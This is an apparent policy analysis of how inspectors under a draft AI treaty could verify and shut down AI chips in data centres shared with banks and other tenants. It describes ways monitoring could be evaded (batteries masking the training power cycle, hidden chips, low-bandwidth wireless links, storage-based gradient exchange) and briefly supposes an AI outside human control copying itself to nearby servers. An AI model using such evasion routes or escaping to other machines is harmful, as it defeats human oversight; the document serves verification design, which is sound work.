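There is some reason for optimism, because unrelated servers may hide the training cycle less than they hide a few hundred undeclared chips in power accounting. A steady load raises the meter reading without affecting the cycle, and random changes in many servers partly cancel out. Suppose the power use of each of the 24,000 ordinary servers varies by about 50 watts from second to second, independently of the others. Their total then varies by:

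50 W × √24,000 ≈ 7.7 kW

The AI chips work in step, so the changes in their power draw add up. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the chips' power draw drops by about 30% while they exchange gradients. For 5,000 H100s at 700 watts each, that is 1,050 kilowatts, which would be obvious. For 100 chips it is 21 kilowatts, and for 16 it is 3.4 kilowatts, less than half of the ordinary servers' variation. A meter on the whole building could therefore detect a large training run but might easily miss a small one.

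This estimate fails if the ordinary servers are also synchronised, for instance because they all start a task at the same moment each second. Kimpson and colleagues warn that non-AI programs with a similar cycle would set off false alarms, as would some kinds of inference, such as running a large batch of test questions. Separating the hardware would prevent false alarms from programs on the ordinary servers, but not from these kinds of inference.

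Batteries could also hide the cycle. A large enough battery can supply extra power while the chips calculate and recharge while they wait, so a meter outside shows steady demand. Owners may have good reasons to install such batteries, because large swings in demand cause trouble for the grid. Inspectors would have to put their meter between the battery and the AI racks. In a mixed building, a meter there would also exclude the bank's servers if they have their own circuits.

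Even a perfect reading of the cycle shows only that somebody is training a model, not how large the run is, and the draft permits training below its thresholds. With 16-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, the 5,000 H100s could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 67 minutes, or only about 13 of Kimpson and colleagues' five-minute periods. They would need more than four days to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Even with 8-bit numbers, which would halve these times, a method that takes a day to catch a disguised run could still allow it to be stopped before it reaches the ban.

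Scientists who use AI chips for simulations need a way to show that they aren't training a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests inspecting their code, repeating parts of the job, or moving the work to other processors. *Article VII* would also let inspectors restrict the precision of the numbers the chips use, to help tell AI from other work. A mixed facility has an advantage here because its ordinary servers could take some of the simulations.

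### What a separate AI network has to include

To put a boundary around the AI network, the owner has to give the AI servers their own switches and outside connection. Large clusters normally already have a dedicated internal network for exchanging gradients, so most of the work is in separating the slower links that carry requests and files. Separation would be harder at a site such as Perlmutter, the Californian supercomputer whose CPU and GPU sections share one fast network.

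Inspectors would trace the cables to make sure that no other link leaves the boundary. They would also check the management port, a separate connection that engineers use to restart a server remotely, and rule out wireless links. Scher and Thiergart point out that 500 Mbit/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a distributed training run, and they suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals. Enclosing 156 racks is much easier if they stand together in a cage or hall than if they are scattered among the bank's racks.

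Host processors have to stay inside the boundary because they are in the same servers as the AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a dishonest CPU could give an AI chip instructions that don't appear in the chip's own log. A network tap wouldn't record these instructions either, since they never leave the server. Even if the AI chips are in a separate building, inspectors therefore need to check the host's software, or at least compare the chip time used with the declared jobs.

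Inspectors could also check the servers' memory. Cankaya describes a test in which they fill all of it with random data and then ask for randomly chosen parts. A server that had kept a hidden model would lack the space for all the random data. The test takes tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if it includes their built-in drives. However, an ordinary server on the same network could store some of the data and send it back. This would add only one or two microseconds to the reply, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that inspectors can measure this delay from elsewhere on the network. Disconnecting the AI network during the test is simpler, and it wouldn't disturb the bank if the bank had its own network.

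Storage should be inside the boundary if it serves only the AI chips. Training data then crosses once, when it arrives, and checkpoints don't have to cross at all. If the AI chips share storage with the bank, the link to that storage needs a tap, and the owner has to explain everything that passes through. Two groups of chips that can write to the same storage can also exchange gradients through it, even if no cable connects them directly, so a bandwidth limit has to cover that route as well.

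The servers that run agents' tools probably belong outside the boundary around the AI chips. Only the text and pictures that the model receives would then have to cross it, rather than every website and software package the agents download. The cloud company could also use the same CPU servers for payroll when no agent needs them, because inspectors would only need to record what the servers send to the AI chips. Inspectors couldn't tell from these records whether somebody was training a model on the CPUs, but they would have the same problem if the CPUs were in a separate building.

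## Protecting other users during inspections and shutdowns

Inspections and shutdowns at a mixed facility could harm users that have nothing to do with AI. If a bank rents racks there, foreign inspectors could walk past its servers, film its technicians and record its network traffic, and an order to switch off the AI chips in the next row could cut the bank's power. Much of this harm can be avoided without moving the bank's servers or the chips, because inspectors can limit what they look at and engineers can switch off part of a building.

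### What inspectors could learn about the neighbours

Inspectors can learn something useful about a server's owner without logging in. A label may show the customer's name, and an attacker who knows the model of a firewall knows which weaknesses to try. Under the draft agreement, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site to approve a monitored training run, so some inspectors would work for a rival government.

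| Method | What it could reveal about a neighbour | How to limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Customers' names, types of equipment, security weaknesses | Fixed routes; covers over labels and screens |
| Cameras | Technicians' faces and shifts, passwords typed in view | Cameras aimed only at AI racks; footage processed on site |
| Network recorders | Who communicates with whom, when and how much | A separate network for the AI servers |
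| Power meters | How busy a bank or hospital is | Reports of unexplained loads only |
| Searches of ordinary racks | Number and type of servers | One yes-or-no answer per rack |

Network records are probably the most sensitive. Encryption hides the contents of most traffic but not the addresses, times and amounts, which could show that a ministry had begun exchanging files with a missile manufacturer. Storing only hashes hides the addresses too, but it protects short, predictable messages less well. A six-digit login code has only a million possibilities, so somebody could hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each message before hashing it prevents this.

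Separating AI chips from other hardware does not protect outsiders' data that is on the AI chips. For example, a hospital may send patients' records to a model it rents from a cloud company, or a developer may train a model on bank data. Scher and colleagues list health records, trade secrets, classified material and banking data among what inspectors might find in training data. Their draft has inspectors view this data under supervision, with a system that logs their access, and bars them from taking data or storage devices out of the facility.

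### Limiting what inspectors see

The simplest protection is to escort inspectors along a fixed route from the entrance to the AI racks. Inspectors may never pass another customer's equipment if the AI racks have their own hall near the entrance, but a fixed route protects very little if the racks are scattered around the building.

But inspectors can't always stay on the route. Baker points out that an owner could hide AI chips in declared server rooms, in areas that supposedly contain no chips, or in secret rooms. The racks a bank most wants to cover are therefore good places to hide chips, and a permanent right to keep them covered would defeat the search.

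A compromise is to let inspectors choose the racks but restrict what they may ask about them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests something similar to protect trade secrets: inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and look at randomly chosen chips or racks. The purpose there is to check whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment, but the method also suits a search for hidden chips:

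1. The inspectors pick a rack number at random and put a temporary seal on the rack, so that nobody can remove a chip.
2. The owner covers the labels and screens nearby.
3. An inspector opens the rack and looks for AI chips.
4. The inspector reports only whether the rack contains any.

At the imaginary site with 4,000 ordinary racks, a monthly search of 370 would record only 370 yes-or-no answers. The inspector would still have seen the servers, so the method relies partly on the inspector's discretion. If the bank distrusted both superpowers, an inspector from a third country could do the search. The method resembles managed access in chemical weapons inspections.

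The order of the visit also matters. Wasil and colleagues describe chemical weapons inspections that begin with a tour of the facility, followed by a detailed plan, the physical inspection and a review of records. In a mixed data centre, inspectors could start with the floor plan instead, because a general tour would expose every tenant before the inspectors had decided what they needed to see.

A computer in the building could compare successive camera images and send the inspectors a short message, such as "server removed from rack 12 at 14:05". The footage would stay in a locked store that needs one key from the owner and another from the inspectors, who would open it only if they disputed an event. Both sides would have to trust the computer, a difficulty that also arises when inspectors re-run declared jobs.

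### Where the information goes

Confidentiality rules can deter inspectors from leaking what they learn. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, and Article X of their draft requires precautions to protect commercial and state secrets.

But Article X also requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, including inspection results and monitoring data. If an inspector wrote down the layout of a German bank's servers, both governments could receive it without anyone breaking a rule. Limits on what inspectors collect would therefore protect the bank much more than promises about what they will do with it. The draft could also exempt information about unrelated users from the duty to share.

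The draft's challenge inspections also put other users' data at risk. A state has up to 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and during that time officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. In a mixed building, those people could include a bank's technician carrying a broken drive full of customer records. The officials need to check that the object isn't an AI chip, and they can do this by looking at it or X-raying it, without reading the drive.

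### Military sites

Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military installations, because inspections and chip tracking there are more likely to leak sensitive information. They rate this as highly feasible within one to two years. The case for separation is stronger for a military site than for a bank, because even on their way to the AI hall, foreign inspectors might pass equipment that the state would never show them. The state might refuse the inspection altogether for that reason.

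Some military computing can't easily be moved, though. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may own more than 16 H100-equivalents for purposes unrelated to AI, and may not want any monitoring. Their draft allows lighter physical access at such sites, but they acknowledge that other states might consider this unfair. They also mention an alternative agreement that could treat all AI data centres as military facilities because of the danger they pose. That would create the combination that Scher and Thiergart want to avoid, unless the new military sites held no other secrets.

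Lighter inspection also gives a state a reason to put its AI chips near military secrets. A treaty could remove this incentive by applying special access rules only to sites that were sensitive before it took effect, and by forbidding states to add AI chips to those sites.

### When the neighbour is the threat

Neighbouring tenants can also endanger an AI company. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, worry about American and Chinese companies renting racks in the same building. They use "colocation" in the industry sense of renting space in a shared data centre, and say it accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity.

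A spy would mainly want the model's weights, or parameters. Shah and Feldman describe two ways to get them. A tenant or contractor with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a component with an altered one, or an attacker could exploit flaws in shared software, GPUs, or management and cooling systems. Their argument is plausible, but they don't cite a case in which a neighbouring tenant stole a model this way. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which American officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance.

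This is a reason to keep a company's AI chips away from untrusted tenants, whether or not those tenants use AI. A separation rule would only partly do that, because it would move the bank out but a Chinese AI company could still rent the next rack in an AI-only facility. Consolidation could increase the risk by bringing chips from many small owners into a few large buildings.

A US rule of January 2025 addressed the problem at a smaller scale by requiring certain model weights to be kept on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead. They recommend that AI companies find out who their neighbours are, and that regulators set standards for access, staff screening and the hardware that enters a building. Treaty inspectors would also want to check incoming hardware, so one set of checks at the loading dock could serve both purposes. But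 the inspectors would have regular access to the building, so an AI company would have good reason to screen them too.

### Four ways to switch off the chips

If inspectors can't determine what the chips are doing, Article VII requires the owner to power them down. At the hypothetical site, 5,000 H100s in 625 servers fill eight rows of racks, and the other 200 rows hold 24,000 ordinary servers. The times below are rough estimates for staff who are already on site and know the wiring.

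| What loses power | Time | How a chip might still run | Proof that the chips stay off | Harm to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building | Minutes | On a hidden power supply | Meters and heat measurements, even from outside | All 24,000 ordinary servers stop |
| The hall | Seconds to minutes | On a circuit from another hall | Locked breakers and a hall meter | Everything else in the hall stops |
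| The AI rows | Minutes | On a second feed that nobody noticed | Locked breakers and row meters | None, if the rows hold only AI servers |
| Single AI servers | About three hours | In a server that somebody missed or plugged back in | Cameras, seals, or removal from the racks | Almost none |

The last estimate assumes one minute per server. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server has six power supplies, so staff would have to unplug 3,750 cables, which would take four people about 2.6 hours. They could open the breakers for the rows first and then unplug the servers. This would cut the power quickly and still provide the stronger proof that unplugging gives.

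A software command would be faster than either, but it is weaker evidence because a server shut down this way still has electricity, and an engineer can restart it remotely. Article VII also mentions mechanisms on the chips that would let the agreement's governing council disable the chips remotely. These wouldn't disrupt the bank at all, but Scher and colleagues don't consider current chips secure enough to rely on such mechanisms.

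Keeping the chips off requires continual checks, because an owner can restore power in seconds by closing a breaker. At 8-bit precision, the 5,000 H100s could pass the draft's approval threshold in about 34 minutes. A row that should be off is much easier to monitor than a working one because its expected load is zero. A single busy AI server drawing 10 kilowatts would stand out on the row's meter.

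Scher and Thiergart suggest taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table, which would prove even more clearly that they are shut down. A camera can then show that they have no power, cooling or network connection. Putting 625 servers back would take days, so the inspectors would have time to react. But the chips would be easier to carry away, so the inspectors would have to guard them.

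### Wiring and cooling

Whether engineers can switch off only the AI rows depends on where those rows' circuits branch off from other users' circuits. Electricity usually enters a data centre through transformers and large switches, then passes through backup batteries and distribution panels to the rows and racks, with breakers at each stage. If the AI rows have their own panels, engineers can open the breakers for those panels and leave the bank's servers running. If the rows share a panel with the bank, engineers have to use breakers closer to the racks.

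Grouping the AI racks together does much to protect other users during a shutdown. If the site's 156 AI racks were instead spread over 156 rows of 20 racks, with one in each row, cutting power to those rows would also stop 2,964 ordinary racks with nearly 17,800 servers, about three-quarters of the total. Engineers could avoid this by switching off each AI rack separately, if each had its own breaker.

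Backup equipment makes shutdown more complicated. Servers in a modern data centre commonly have two power feeds and keep running if one fails, so the engineers would need to open 16 breakers to shut down the eight AI rows. Cutting the building's grid connection alone doesn't switch anything off, because batteries take over at once and generators start soon afterwards. Scher and Thiergart specify that a complete shutdown has to include the backup supply. Some racks also contain their own batteries, which can run the servers for a few minutes.

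Many halls have an emergency button that cuts all the power at once in case of fire or electric shock. It is the fastest shutdown option but also the least selective, so it suits only a hall without other users.

Any cooling that the bank shares should stay on. Switching off the AI servers only reduces the heat that the cooling system must remove, but switching off shared pumps or chillers would overheat the bank's servers. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon in September 2025 showed how quickly a cooling failure can widen an outage. By the first official count, the fire directly damaged 96 government systems, and staff switched off another 551 as a precaution because the cooling had failed. The draft's definition of AI hardware includes cooling equipment, so a shutdown order should explicitly exclude any equipment that the neighbours need.

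Newer liquid-cooled AI racks often have separate pipes. After the power was off, inspectors could also close and seal the valves. This would make the chips harder to restart, because a densely packed rack overheats quickly without coolant.

Very large shutdowns can also affect people outside the building. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid at once after a power line fault, and grid operators had to act to stop the voltage from rising too far. Together, the four large AI campuses in Epoch AI's catalogue have more than twice that much electrical capacity for computing. An order covering several such campuses should require them to be shut down in stages, with the grid operators' help.

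### What happens when a whole building loses power

A fire in South Korea shows how much harm a complete shutdown can do. On 15 October 2022, batteries caught fire in the basement of a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul. Firefighters needed to use water, so the operator cut the power to the building. About 32,000 servers belonging to the internet company Kakao stopped, compared with the 24,000 ordinary servers at the imaginary site.

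Kakao runs the messaging app that most South Koreans use, along with payment, taxi and map services. It took 127.5 hours, more than five days, to restore all its services. Naver, another large internet company with servers in the building, restored its main services within hours because it could run them from other data centres. Kakao had copies of its data elsewhere, but some of the tools it needed to switch over were in the building that had lost power.

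The harm from a shutdown therefore depends heavily on how well each tenant has prepared. Kakao's outage was probably more harmful than a planned shutdown would be, because the fire damaged equipment and nobody had time to move services beforehand. But it is a fair example of what could happen if inspectors demanded an immediate shutdown of a mixed building. A treaty could require tenants in such buildings to keep a working backup at another site, though a small hospital might find that harder to afford than a bank would.

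### Two statements about collateral damage

Scher and Thiergart warn that unplugging an entire data centre would harm others if it contained important non-AI computing, "hence the importance of avoiding co-location". A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that "data centers can likely be shut down without much collateral damage". Aaron Scher co-wrote both statements, which appear to conflict.

The two statements probably concern different kinds of harm. The later one helps explain why the draft doesn't require AI chips to be far from cities, so the people at risk are more likely to be those who live near the building than those who rent servers in it. Cutting the power to a data centre doesn't injure people nearby, but it can stop a bank's payments. Scher and colleagues don't mention mixed facilities in that passage, so their statement is poor evidence that shutting one down would be harmless.

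*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down AI systems that are confined to data centres as "relatively technically straightforward". This claim is about technical feasibility and doesn't address who else would lose power.

Selective shutdown removes most of the remaining conflict. Scher and Thiergart list unplugging particular chips or servers, while the rest of the data centre keeps its power, as an alternative to unplugging everything. Their warning is therefore a better argument for separate circuits for AI chips than for separate buildings. An owner who has grouped the AI racks and put them on their own breakers can comply with an Article VII order without shutting down the bank's servers.

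However, selective shutdown works only if the inspectors know where the AI chips are. If they suspect that the owner has hidden chips among the ordinary servers, switching off the registered ones won't reassure them. Koopmanschap and Barten reserve complete shutdown for cases like this, where monitoring and powering off the hardware still leave some doubt. A recent search of the ordinary racks would reduce that doubt, at least for large hidden clusters, so there would be less pressure to switch off the whole building.

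It also requires the owner's cooperation. Article XII lets states sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort to stop someone from building superintelligence. Those states must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A state that cuts a power line or bombs a substation from outside can't shut down some rows of racks and spare others. A separate building would protect the bank far better than a separate row, if the two buildings didn't share a power supply.

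An emergency might be just as hard to contain. Barnett and colleagues warn that an AI system acting outside human control, or being used by a criminal for a large cyberattack, would be much harder to stop once it had spread to computers outside data centres. In a mixed facility, it might first copy itself to the ordinary servers nearby. Most of these would run a large model very slowly, if at all, but they could store its weights or keep its other programs running. Engineers could first disconnect the AI network and cut power to the AI rows, then investigate the ordinary servers before deciding whether to stop them too.

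### Services that run on the AI chips

Even a shutdown that switched off only the AI chips would harm the people who use them. A hospital may rely on a model to flag urgent scans, and a bank may use one to detect fraud. Moving their ordinary servers to another building wouldn't help, because these services run on the chips that are switched off.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a shutdown plan must specify what has to stop, who can authorise the shutdown, how other components will respond, and which functions must continue by independent means. Article VII covers the first two, since it applies to AI hardware and leaves the decision to the Coalition Technical Body. It doesn't require owners to list the essential services that run on their chips or arrange substitutes.

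The draft doesn't set a notice period either. A reasonable period would depend on the size of the cluster. The 5,000 H100s would need more than two days to reach the compute threshold for the draft's ban, so the Technical Body could often give a hospital several hours to move its scans to another provider. An owner with 100,000 H100s could reach the threshold in 2.8 hours, so the hospital would need a substitute that was already running.
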